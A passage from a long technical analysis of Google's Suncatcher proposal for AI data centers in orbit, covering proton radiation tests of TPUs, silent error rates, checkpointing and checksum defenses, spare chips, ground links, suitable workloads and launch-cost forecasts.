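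The beam's dose rate ranged from about 2 rad per minute, 7,000 times the average in orbit, to 1,000 rad per minute, enough to deliver five years' worth of orbital radiation in 45 seconds.

The HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. Its tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year total. The team exposed one chip to 15,000 rad, as much as it would receive in a century in Suncatcher's orbit. It still ran the compute tests and the transformer correctly, and no chip failed permanently from the dose. Beals called the chips surprisingly radiation-hard, which is fair for this kind of damage.

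The test delivered its radiation dose quickly, but some components, especially a type of transistor common in voltage regulators, degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly. The power circuits around the chips would therefore need slower tests of their own.

### How often errors occurred

The table gives the average dose between faults in the first version of the preprint and in the 2026 revision. The last two columns are calculated from the revised figures, a dose of 150 rad a year, and an assumed eight chips per host server.

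| Fault | First version | Revision | Faults per year in orbit | Time between faults with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result that no check reports | 107 rad, in one run | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 per chip | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip | 15 minutes |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip | 29 hours |
| Host processor fault | 450 rad | 450 rad | 0.33 per host | 21 hours |
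| Host memory fault | 400 rad | 400 rad | 0.38 per host | 19 hours |

Physicists usually express such rates as a cross-section, the area a target would have if every proton that crossed it caused a fault. In the revision, one rad corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimeter, so the cross-section in square centimeters is

σ = 1 / (7.9 × 10⁶ × D) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻⁷ / D

where D is the average dose between faults in rads. For silent data corruption, the wrong results in the table's first row, D is about 17. That makes the cross-section about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimeters, roughly the size of a bacterium. Almost every proton passes through the chip harmlessly, but a dose of 150 rad a year means about 38 protons per second through each square centimeter.

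The conversion is approximate because it assumes protons at their full 67 MeV. According to the first version, the smaller heat sink was 3 millimeters of copper or 10 of aluminum, which would slow the protons to around 40 MeV, and slower protons deposit more energy per millimeter.

The figures for silent corruption changed most between the two versions. In the first, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported a fault in the processor's logic or on-chip memory about every 150 rad. They put silent corruption at one event per 107 rad, averaged over 84 events in a single run. The cross-section they gave for it, 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimeters, corresponds to one event per 125 rad by their own formula, not 107. They cautioned that they needed more data.

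The revision drops these figures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues now find silent corruption every 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload. They attribute it to the logic and on-chip memory because wrong results appeared without any error flag from the HBM. The 2025 figures underestimate the rate of silent corruption, the most troublesome kind of fault, by a factor of five or more.

### What the rates mean for a chatbot

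The first version's estimate of one failure per 10 million inferences comes from a rounded rate of one memory error per 50 rad, or three errors per chip per year. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so the estimate holds only if a chip completes about one inference per second. The revised estimate of one failure per 3 million inferences depends on the same assumption.

Real workloads can differ a lot from that. If a long answer occupied eight chips for ten seconds, the chance of a silent error during that time would be about 1 in 45,000. Chips usually serve many users at once, so one fault could spoil several answers or none. Many errors would have no noticeable effect, because a slightly wrong number inside a model often doesn't change the words it produces.

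A fault can also affect more than one answer. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a small AI accelerator that sorted images into ten classes while protons of 20 to 58 MeV hit it. Seven faults interrupted the work and required anything from a program restart to a full power cycle. Two others produced wrong answers while everything seemed to be running normally. In the longer of these, the accelerator gave the same wrong class for 39 images in a row, at its usual speed. The system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The researchers did not see the stuck answer again after a scheduled reset of the chip's configuration.

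Periodic resets might be an easy precaution for a chatbot in orbit. An operator could also send each chip a question with a known answer every few minutes, which would reveal a persistent fault but not a momentary one.

### Why training is more vulnerable

A training job on 10,000 chips would have a memory error about every 17 minutes at the rounded rate of three per chip per year, or about every 15 minutes using the unrounded figure of 44 rad per error. Silent errors would occur about every 6 minutes. If each of the 81 satellites in Google's example cluster carried 64 chips, the cluster would have 5,184 chips and the intervals would be almost twice as long.

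The damage from a silent error depends on which bit flips. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit changes the number by less than 1 percent, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

When the chips average their adjustments, an enormous value from one chip would reach every copy of the model within seconds. That error would be easy to spot because the model's performance would collapse. Smaller errors are harder to find. Training tolerates some random noise, but nobody has published a test of how a large model turns out after thousands of undetected radiation errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues said in 2025 that the effect on training needed more study.

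The errors would also arrive in bursts. Earth's magnetic field is off-center, so the inner radiation belt dips lowest over South America and the South Atlantic, a region called the South Atlantic Anomaly. Low satellites pick up much of their proton dose there. If nine tenths of the dose arrived in a tenth of the time, a 10,000-chip job in the anomaly would have a memory error about every 100 seconds and a silent error every 40 seconds. Outside it, memory errors would be more than two hours apart. As with eclipses, all the satellites in a cluster would enter the anomaly together.

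### Failures in training runs on Earth

Large training jobs on Earth fail often too. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics chips, about one every three hours. HBM faults caused 72 of them, and silent data corruption caused six. In its 2023 report on its first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

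| Fault in a job with 16,384 chips | Meta's training run | Same number of chips in Suncatcher's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| HBM failure or uncorrectable error | Every 18 hours | Every 9 minutes |
| Silent data corruption | Every 9 days, counting only detected cases | Every 4 minutes |

By this comparison, memory errors would be more than 100 times as frequent in orbit as on Earth, and silent errors thousands of times as frequent. The comparison is rough, because the chips are different and Meta's engineers could count only the corruption they found. Some of Meta's memory failures may have needed new hardware, whereas most radiation errors disappear once the software reloads the data. Even so, the gap is large enough that training software built for use on Earth would need substantial changes.

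### Error-correcting memory and hardened chips

Space engineers have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips, which have special circuits or materials that resist faults. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* lists two hardened chips on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a small controller and a programmable AMD chip. The paper rules out hardened chips for AI computing in orbit because they cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind standard chips. Suncatcher has to accept faults in standard chips and deal with their effects.

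Error-correcting memory handles the simplest errors. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. If the memory detects an error it can't repair, called an uncorrectable error, the hardware reports it, and the program can stop before it uses the bad data.

Most of the uncorrectable errors probably came from single particles that disturbed several bits at once or hit the memory's control circuits, and those would happen in orbit too. The intense beam could have added more by flipping a second bit in a 64-bit group before the memory had repaired the first, but this is less likely. Trillium's 32 gigabytes of HBM would hold 4 billion such groups, so about 90,000 separate flips would have to build up before two were likely to fall in the same one. The team couldn't compare corrected with uncorrected errors, because the memory's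 firmware reports single-bit corrections only above a threshold that users can't change.

Check bits of this kind protect stored data but can't detect errors in multiplications inside the processor, which helps explain why silent errors come from there.

### Saving progress and starting again

When the hardware reports an error, a training job can return to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything needed to continue. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A rule from 1974 gives the best interval between checkpoints as

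τ = √(2CM)

where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. The share of time lost to saving and repeated work is then about √(2C/M).

Suppose a job running on 10,000 chips takes 30 seconds to save its progress. On Earth, at the failure rate Meta reported, it would be interrupted about every five hours, so it should save every 17 minutes and would lose about 6 percent of its time. In orbit, if each uncorrectable memory error stopped the whole job, it should save every 4 minutes and would lose about a quarter of its time. Restarting would take up still more.

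Faster checkpoints would reduce the loss in orbit, to about 10 percent if each took 5 seconds. If every satellite held a full copy of the model, a satellite with a memory error could also fetch a good copy from a neighbor. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the full training state might take up 1.2 terabytes, which a laser link running at 9.6 terabits per second could send in one second. The other satellites would wait briefly instead of going back to a checkpoint from minutes earlier. Reported memory errors would then be tolerable, as long as the links worked.

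Host servers need the same planning. In a 10,000-chip job with eight chips per host, host faults would occur about every ten hours, almost three times as often as chip crashes. Each host fault could also stop eight chips at once.

None of this helps with silent corruption, because the job gets no signal to return to an earlier checkpoint. It may even save the wrong numbers in its next checkpoint.

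### Checking the arithmetic

The most direct way to catch silent errors is to do each calculation on two chips and compare the results. With a third chip, the satellite can use the result that at least two chips agree on. But two chips use twice the power, so a satellite that duplicated every calculation would do half as much useful work. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes the same drawback when several processors or software checks are used to make AI chips more reliable.

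Because the radiation comes in bursts, a cluster could limit its loss of output by duplicating its calculations only while it crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly. If the crossings took up a tenth of the time and accounted for nine tenths of the errors, this would catch most of the silent errors and reduce total output by about 5 percent. The cluster could also save a checkpoint just before each crossing.

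Matrix multiplication, the main job of a TPU, can be checked with even less computation. To test whether C is the product of the matrices A and B, the chip adds up each column of A to make one extra row. It multiplies that row by B along with the rows of A, and the extra row's result should equal the column sums of C. If A has 4,096 rows, the extra row adds 1/4,096 to the multiplication, plus the work of adding up the columns.

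Beam tests give some idea of how well such a check would work. *Thinking Inside the Box* describes TPU tests with neutrons, protons and heavy ions, equivalent to more than 1,000 years in space. Some TPUs are much smaller than Trillium, but they have a similar basic layout, with a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbors. In these tests, a fault typically corrupted a rectangular block of the output, whereas many earlier studies had modeled a fault as one flipped bit.

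Column sums would usually detect such a block, because several errors in the same column are unlikely to cancel out exactly. A chip that also checks the row sums can find and fix a single wrong number, but it generally can't reconstruct a whole block, so it would have to repeat the multiplication. This would add almost no computing time at a rate of one silent error per chip every five or six weeks.

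The check misses very small errors, because rounding can make the two sums differ slightly even when the calculation is correct, and the chip must ignore differences of that size. It also misses mistakes outside matrix multiplication, and data corrupted before the chip added up the columns. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers too often study faults at only one level, such as the circuit or the finished program, and so miss how a particle strike leads to a wrong prediction. The paper traces errors through this type of multiplier grid under conditions on Earth and in orbit. Such work could show designers which errors they can safely ignore.

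The team has not yet published beam tests of any of these defenses on Trillium. Checksums look like the most cost-effective option, since duplicating every computation would cancel much of the benefit of cheap solar power.

### How much shielding would help

Aluminum shielding 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A box measuring 1 meter by 1 meter by 30 centimeters, which might hold several dozen chips and their servers, has a surface area of 3.2 square meters, so its walls would weigh about 86 kilograms, or 15 percent of the weight of a Starlink v2 mini satellite. Parts the satellite needs anyway, such as its frame and batteries, could provide some of the shielding if designers arranged them around the chips.

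Doubling the thickness would add at least another 86 kilograms and probably cut the error rate by less than half. By the team's figures, a 67 MeV proton travels 18 millimeters through aluminum, so 20 millimeters would stop it. But the inner belt also contains protons with several hundred MeV, which would pass through. Since the chips already tolerate far more than the expected dose, the extra weight would be better used for more chips, or for the power to check their results.

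### What a proton test leaves out

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not say how many chips they tested, and only one received 15 krad. Their rate for memory errors is based on 203 events, so chance alone would shift it by only about 7 percent. The rate for chip crashes is much less certain because, at one crash per 5 krad, a chip that absorbed 15 krad would have crashed only about three times. Chips of the same model can also respond differently to radiation, and Google would need thousands of them.

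The beam contained only protons, but cosmic rays also include a small number of heavier nuclei, up to iron and beyond. An iron nucleus leaves almost 700 times as much charge along its path as a proton at the same speed, so it can cause faults that protons rarely or never do. The most dangerous is latch-up, in which the charge opens a path for a large current that can burn out the chip and keeps flowing until the power is cut. Thicker shielding doesn't help much, because many of these nuclei are too fast to stop. They are rare in orbit, but even a rare destructive fault would matter across thousands of chips over five years.

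Heavy-ion tests are harder on a packaged AI chip. The ions from many accelerators travel less than a millimeter through solid material, so they can't reach the silicon under a heat sink and circuit board. Testers have to thin the chip or use one of the few accelerators that produce much faster ions. *Thinking Inside the Box* shows that such tests on TPUs are possible, but Google has not reported one for Trillium.

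Radiation results for one chip are also a poor guide to how another will perform. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* cites earlier work that found Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for cameras and similar devices, suitable only for short missions in low orbit. Trillium tolerated a far higher total dose than that finding would suggest. In the tests of the small image-sorting accelerator, all nine failures began while a wide beam also covered the memory and other circuits on the board, and none began under a narrower beam. Google's beam covered an 8-centimeter circle, and a Suncatcher satellite would have many supporting parts outside that area, including laser-link transceivers and power-control electronics.

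Solar storms are another uncertainty. The 150 rad figure is an average for a typical year, but a large solar eruption can send out fast protons for days. Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection near the poles, which a satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit passes on every lap. Operators could pause training during a severe storm, but pausing a chatbot would interrupt service for its users.

The prototype that Google launched in October 2026 will test how well its TPUs withstand radiation in orbit, as Rojas reported. At the revised rates, its four chips together would have only about 35 silent errors and 14 uncorrectable memory errors a year, even if they ran continuously.

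## Failed chips, links to the ground and suitable AI work

When a TPU fails in one of Google's data centers, a technician replaces it, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe as fairly simple and cheap. Nobody can do that on a Suncatcher satellite, so the simplest solution they suggest is to launch spare chips and switch to them as others fail. They don't say how many spares a satellite would need.

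### Spare chips instead of technicians

The number depends on how often AI chips fail permanently, which operators rarely publish. Much of the public evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates a failure rate of about 9 percent a year from the run's 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9 percent may be too high. Leaving out the memory failures gives 6 percent. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev uses 12 percent as a design assumption, but that rate applies to a whole 5-kilowatt computing unit.

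If a share f of the chips fails each year, (1 − f)⁵ of them are left after five years. For a satellite that needs 64 chips:

| Failures per year | Chips left out of 64 | Spares needed to end with 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 47 | 24 |
| 9% | 40 | 39 |
| 12% | 34 | 58 |

These are averages, and at 9 percent a satellite would need about 13 more spares to be 95 percent sure of ending with 64 working chips. It could also manage with fewer spares because its solar panels fade too. If they kept 85 percent of their power, the satellite could run only 54 chips at the end of its life and would need about 23 spares instead of 39.

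A spare chip adds less weight than a working one because it needs no solar panels or radiators of its own while it is switched off. Turyshev allows 5 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing hardware. At that weight, 39 spares for 64 working chips add about 3 kilograms per kilowatt. That is 5 percent of the weight of his complete system and about 12 percent of the weight of a satellite as light as a Starlink v2 mini. Buying 103 chips to do the work of 64 adds more to the cost than the extra weight does.

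But chips aren't the only parts that fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026), citing IBM's experience with its AI clusters, puts hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. Even at 2 percent a month, only 30 percent of the machines would still work after five years without repairs. That forecast is too pessimistic for a satellite, because its designers can duplicate the parts most likely to break, but it shows why a few extra chips may not be enough.

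The network also has to be able to reach the spares. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles this on the ground. It identifies the host servers, which each manage four chips, as the main obstacle to keeping a large machine available. A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 hosts, and if each host works 99.9 percent of the time, all 512 work at once only 60 percent of the time. Google therefore connects blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, whose tiny mirrors can redirect light in milliseconds to replace a faulty block. A full Ironwood machine can run four 2,048-chip jobs and keep 16 of its 144 blocks in reserve.

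A Suncatcher cluster could similarly work around a failed satellite by pointing its laser terminals at a spare. Inside a satellite, the chips would need either their own switch or software that routes data around a failed chip.

Faults also have to be detected automatically. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of 1,168 graphics chips over two and a half years, describes a memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. Chips in orbit can still be reset, so good monitoring could save some that would otherwise be counted as failed.

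### Robots or new satellites

Robots have already repaired equipment in space, though slowly. Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras while controlled from the ground. Spacecraft have also docked with aging satellites to extend their lives. Turyshev points out that none of this comes close to the hundreds of unsupervised part swaps a year that an orbital data center would need.

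He estimates about 400 such operations a year for each megawatt of computing, most of them planned upgrades. Google's example cluster, with roughly 1.8 megawatts of computing, would need about two a day. If robots completed 99 percent of them, about seven a year would still need outside help.

Google's design makes robotic repair harder because it uses 81 separate satellites. Each would need its own repair machinery, or a robot would have to fly between them and dock each time. Turyshev warns that free-flying robots are poorly suited to pushing connectors into a flexible, unanchored spacecraft, and prefers robots braced against a structure or running on rails. His robots, tools, removable parts and spares add 5 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with about 26 kilograms per kilowatt for an entire satellite of Starlink's weight.

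Replacing whole satellites looks more natural for Google. Turyshev argues against it for his own design, in which a 100-kilowatt satellite weighs 5 tonnes. Replacing each one every four years would require launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt, ten times as much as replacing only the computing units. But his full maintenance plan, which covers much more than those units, still requires 5.3 to 9 tonnes. Satellites as light per kilowatt as Starlink's, replaced every five years, would require about 5.1 tonnes. Chips, batteries and radiators would increase that figure, so the case for replacing whole satellites depends on keeping them light.

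A cluster could also keep a whole spare satellite in reserve. Turyshev calculates that with two losses every ten years, each removing a tenth of the capacity, waiting 180 days for each replacement would reduce the cluster's total output by 1 percent. Switching on a spare within a day would cut that loss to less than 0.01 percent. His target is a 1 to 3 percent chance of total failure per satellite per year. At that rate, the 81-satellite cluster would lose 4 to 12 satellites in five years.

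### Chips that age faster than satellites

A working chip can also become a poor use of a satellite's power as newer chips become more efficient. According to figures from Jouppi and colleagues, Google's training machines improved about 29-fold in calculations per watt between 2017 and 2025. A factor of two came from using shorter, 8-bit numbers. Even without it, efficiency rose by an average of 40 percent a year. At that rate, after five years a new chip would do about five times as much work with the same power. Progress was uneven, with almost no gain between 2021 and 2023.

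Turyshev gives a formula that combines outdated chips with failed ones. If chips fail at a rate λ and the newest hardware improves at a rate g, a satellite that lasts T years does as much work as an up-to-date, fully working one would do in

(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) / (λ + g)

years. With 9 percent failures, 40 percent improvement and a life of five years, the result is about 2.1 years. Without any failures it would be 2.4 years, so outdated chips cost far more than dead ones.

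Chips in data centers on the ground also become outdated, but operators can install new ones in the same buildings. In orbit, they can't reuse the solar panels and radiators this way because they can't get new chips to them.

It still makes sense for Google to run a satellite's chips until they fail, because electricity in orbit is free once the satellite is up. Old chips are evidently still useful when computing is scarce. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, notes that Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and that Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. But the chips' work is worth less in their later years, so Google has to recover most of the cost of the launch in the early ones.

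### Reaching the ground

Radio is fast enough to send text to the ground. If each of the 5,184 chips in a cluster of 81 satellites produced 1,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, the cluster would send down about 170 megabits per second, well within the capacity of satellite radio. The test satellite sent down its first answer, a haiku, as it passed over the Norwegian islands of Svalbard, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), a Chinese news report.

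Larger amounts of data need lasers. In November 2025, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called NASA's TBIRD the fastest such link, at 200 gigabits per second, and Turyshev still cited it in his April 2026 study. Neither paper was meant to track records, so a faster link may exist by now. TBIRD also set its record sending data down to the ground, whereas training data has to be sent up.

Sending a beam up to a satellite is harder than sending one down because pockets of warm and cool air in the atmosphere bend light slightly. This turbulence disturbs a descending beam only in its last few kilometers, and the receiving station can correct much of the distortion with a flexible mirror. A rising beam bends at the start of its path, so a deflection of 10 microradians grows to 6.5 meters by the time the light reaches a satellite 650 kilometers overhead.

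The satellite is also moving at 7.5 kilometers per second. In the time light takes to travel down and back, the satellite moves about 33 meters, while a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope has a radius of only about 12 meters at that distance. The station therefore has to aim ahead of the satellite's apparent position, or its beam will miss.

A satellite that crosses directly overhead stays more than 20 degrees above the horizon for only about 6 minutes. At that angle, the beam crosses about three times as much air as it would straight up, and at lower angles it crosses even more. A station in Svalbard can see a satellite in Suncatcher's orbit on nearly every lap, but stations nearer the equator see it only a few times a day.

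Clouds block lasers completely, and Svalbard is often cloudy. If four stations in different climates each had clear skies 60 percent of the time, at least one would be clear 97 percent of the time. However, a low satellite usually has only one station in view, so if that station is cloudy, the satellite must wait for the next. The delay hardly matters for an upload, but it would interrupt a chatbot. A commercial service would need a radio backup or a laser link to a communications constellation with satellites always in view of a ground station.

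### How long an upload would take

The table assumes an uninterrupted connection, 2 bytes per model parameter and 4 bytes per token. The laser column also assumes that an uplink could be as fast as TBIRD.

| Data | Size | Radio at 1 Gbps | Laser at 200 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 100 billion parameters | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 80 seconds |
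| 15 trillion tokens of text, about as much as Llama 3 used | 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | 40 minutes |
| Large collection of images and video | 10 petabytes | 2.5 years | 4.6 days |

With only an hour of contact a day, the text would take more than four months to transfer by radio, and the images and video would take nearly four months by laser.

Loading the data before launch is an easy way around much of this. 新智元 reports that Google did so with Gemma 4, the model on its test satellite. Split across 81 satellites, 10 petabytes comes to about 123 terabytes each, which a few solid-state drives can hold. The link would then have to carry only new data and updated models, so slow uploads make training in orbit less convenient but don't rule it out.

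### Which work suits orbit

Orbit best suits batch jobs, which are large tasks with nobody waiting for the answer, such as summarizing a million documents or writing practice problems to train another model. These jobs can wait for the next ground station, pause in Earth's shadow, and run again if a check finds an error. The drawback is that customers usually pay less for work that can wait.

Answering queries is nearly as suitable. The communication delay, one of the objections raised by Joe Morgan, a data center executive who dismisses orbital data centers, matters little for chatbots. Even if the nearest cluster is a quarter of the way around the planet, light gets there and back in less than a tenth of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to write. The delay matters more for live voice conversation, or for programs that consult a model hundreds of times in a row. A silent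 error usually spoils one answer or a few, and software can move users to other chips when one fails. Morgan's other objection, about repairs, is stronger because it applies to every kind of work.

Processing data gathered in space is the AI work with the clearest reason to run in orbit. An imaging satellite might take a gigabyte-sized picture when its customer wants only a list of the ships in it, and sending down just the list saves nearly all the traffic. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) bases its whole framework on this kind of saving. But an imaging satellite with its own AI chip may be able to find the ships without an orbital data center. *Space AI* (2025), a review of the field, cites radiation tests in which a small commercial AI chip kept working, with some loss of performance. The market for processing space data also looks far too small to use the gigawatts of computing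 that Beals has in mind.

Experts disagree most about whether orbital data centers should also do general computing for people on the ground. Google's long-term vision depends on it, and a Starcloud white paper argues for training AI in orbit. Turyshev explicitly does not assume that such general computing would be competitive, and asks only how to maintain an orbital data center once some job has justified putting it there. Delay and bandwidth would allow chatbots and batch jobs to run in either place, so the choice for them depends on cost.

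Training inside one cluster is harder because it needs defenses against silent errors and fast laser links between satellites, which Google has yet to test in orbit. If 6 to 9 percent of chips fail each year, a cluster of 5,184 would also lose about one chip a day. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* concludes that even much larger training runs on the ground can cope with failures by saving their progress, but in orbit this would work only as long as spares last.

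Cluster size also limits training in orbit. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several machines of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data center. The example cluster has fewer chips than one of those machines. It could train a mid-sized model or adapt an existing one to a new task, but a leading model would need many clusters. Jouppi and colleagues also describe Trillium, the chip Google tested for radiation, as focused on inference.

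### Training across several clusters

DiLoCo, the low-communication training method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, could link several clusters. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters, θ. Each trains on its own share of the data for several hundred steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_K. The groups then calculate their average change:

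Δ = θ − (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K

A second optimizer updates the shared parameters using Δ and the direction of earlier changes, and the cycle repeats. In the main experiment, eight groups synchronized every 500 steps and matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though their models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and shrinks each number to 4 bits.

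Synchronizing less often would greatly reduce the bandwidth Suncatcher needs between clusters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and training steps of 1.3 seconds, synchronizing after every step would require about 2.5 terabits per second for each cluster. Synchronizing every 500 steps, or about every 11 minutes, would lower the average to about 5 gigabits per second, and using 4-bit numbers would lower it to just over 1 gigabit per second. Today's satellite lasers could easily carry that between clusters on the same orbit.

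Synchronizing through the ground would be less practical. A cluster that reached a ground station once per orbit would train for about 4,500 steps between contacts, nine times as many as in DiLoCo's main experiment. The longer clusters train apart, the more their parameters diverge and the less useful the average of those parameters becomes.

Google already trains across several sites without this method. It trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, so all the sites had to keep in step, and Jouppi and colleagues report that training achieved 93 percent of its potential progress despite failures and other interruptions. The case for loosening that coupling is stronger in orbit, because clusters spread around one orbit would enter Earth's shadow at different times. At most about a fifth of them would be in shadow at once, and the rest could keep training. The software could also check for silent errors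 at each synchronization. If one cluster's parameters had changed far more than the others', it could leave them out of the average and send that cluster a clean copy, though it could still miss a small error.

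## Launch prices and the cost of computing in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think a launch price of $200 per kilogram is plausible by the mid-2030s. At that price, they argue, power in orbit could cost about as much as electricity for a data center on Earth. They also state that their analysis is not a full economic study.

The launch price forecast is ambitious but not absurd. The comparison with electricity costs is weaker because it includes the cost of launching a satellite but not the cost of building one.

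### The forecast of $200 per kilogram

Many products get cheaper as their makers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, the price after D doublings is

P = P₀ × 0.8^D

where P₀ is the starting price. Solar panels have kept up a rate of about 20 percent for more than 40 years.

For rockets, the team measures output by the total mass SpaceX has launched. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, cost customers at least $30,000 per kilogram in today's money. The price had fallen to about $1,800 per kilogram by the time the much larger Falcon Heavy arrived, after fewer than 100 successful launches and about 400 tonnes of cargo. The team derives a learning rate of about 20 percent from this history. A rough check gives 22 percent, since the price fell 17-fold while the total mass launched doubled 11.2 times,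 from the 165-kilogram dummy satellite on Falcon 1's first successful flight to 400 tonnes.

The forecast then extends the curve from Falcon Heavy. Getting from $1,800 to $200 means dividing the price by nine, which takes

D = ln 9 / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 9.85

doublings. The total mass must therefore grow by a factor of 2^9.85, or about 920, from 400 tonnes to roughly 370,000. SpaceX's next large rocket, Starship, is supposed to carry 200 tonnes per flight in a future version. At that capacity, the job takes about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years.

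Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate that the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram if SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, 72 percent less than in their faster case. Launching that much would take around 52 flights a year.

### How much depends on the starting point

According to the revised preprint, the required mass is highly sensitive to the starting point, and the table shows how much it varies. The first three rows use the team's starting point and the range of learning rates, 18 to 24 percent, that the team found with different choices of data. The last two rows start from a more recent total.

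| Starting price per kg | Mass already launched | Learning rate | Further mass needed for $200 | Flights of 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 400 t | 24% | 100,000 t | 500 |
| $1,800 | 400 t | 20% | 370,000 t | 1,800 |
| $1,800 | 400 t | 18% | 860,000 t | 4,300 |
| $1,800 | 3,000 t | 20% | 2.8 million t | 14,000 |
| $1,500 | 3,000 t | 20% | 1.6 million t | 7,800 |

The figure of 3,000 tonnes is a cautious minimum. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, more than 10,000 SpaceX Starlink satellites are in orbit. If each weighed only 260 kilograms, like an early Starlink v1, they would add 2,600 tonnes to the original 400.

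At 3,000 tonnes, the team's curve predicts a price of about $940 per kilogram, but customers pay more. The preprint itself uses $3,600 for a reusable Falcon 9, and *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, puts current launch costs at about $1,500. So prices have not followed the curve since Falcon Heavy appeared.

The team argues in its defense that a new rocket's introductory price is evidence of the underlying economics, while later prices also reflect how much competition there is. That is reasonable, since SpaceX has had little reason to pass its savings on to customers. But SpaceX could also keep the savings from Starship.

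The earlier price drops also came in jumps, when SpaceX introduced Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy. They look more like the effect of replacing a small rocket with a bigger one than like gradual learning. Starship could well bring another jump, but the size of that jump can't be predicted from a curve based on launched mass.

The forecast also depends on demand for launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the predicted growth unlikely without large constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggest AI in space as one source of demand. This makes the forecast partly circular, because orbital data centers need cheap launches, which in turn depend on demand from customers like orbital data centers. At Starlink's ratio of mass to power, 370,000 tonnes of satellites would supply about 18 gigawatts.

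If the launch price followed the team's curve all the way down, customers would pay about $108 billion in total for the launches along the way, an average of just under $300 per kilogram. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, so the launches would cost about as much as two or three of these data centers. A few rich companies could pay for that if they were confident that the price would fall.

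### Building up the cost from Starship's parts

The team's second method avoids learning curves. It estimates what a Starship would cost SpaceX to build, fuel and refurbish, then divides by the payload and the number of flights. In simplified form, the cost per kilogram is

C = V/n + rV + F

V is the cost of the vehicle per kilogram of payload, n is the number of flights it makes, r is the share of the vehicle's cost spent on refurbishment after each flight, and F is the cost of fuel per kilogram of payload. The preprint puts fuel at about $8 per kilogram and refurbishment at about 1 percent, based on experience with Falcon 9. A Starship that flies once costs $460 per kilogram, so V is about $452.

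| Use of each Starship | Preprint's cost per kg | Cost by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Flies once | $460 | $460 |
| Tenfold reuse | up to $60 | $58 |
| Hundredfold reuse | up to $15 | $17 |
| Hundredfold reuse, refurbishment at 15% | $38 | $80 |

The formula closely matches the first three rows but not the last, so the team probably applies the 15 percent to something less than the whole vehicle. Either way, the cost is far below $200.

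These figures are SpaceX's costs, and Google would also pay SpaceX's profit margin. The first version of the preprint considers margins of up to 75 percent, at which a cost of $60 becomes a price of $240. By the simple formula, each Starship would have to fly about 12 times for the customer price to be $200 at that margin, or about 36 times if it carried 100 tonnes instead of 200. Neither number is unreasonable for a rocket that SpaceX designed for rapid reuse, which makes this method more persuasive than the learning curve, but it doesn't predict when SpaceX will achieve that much reuse.

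### Starship at the end of 2026

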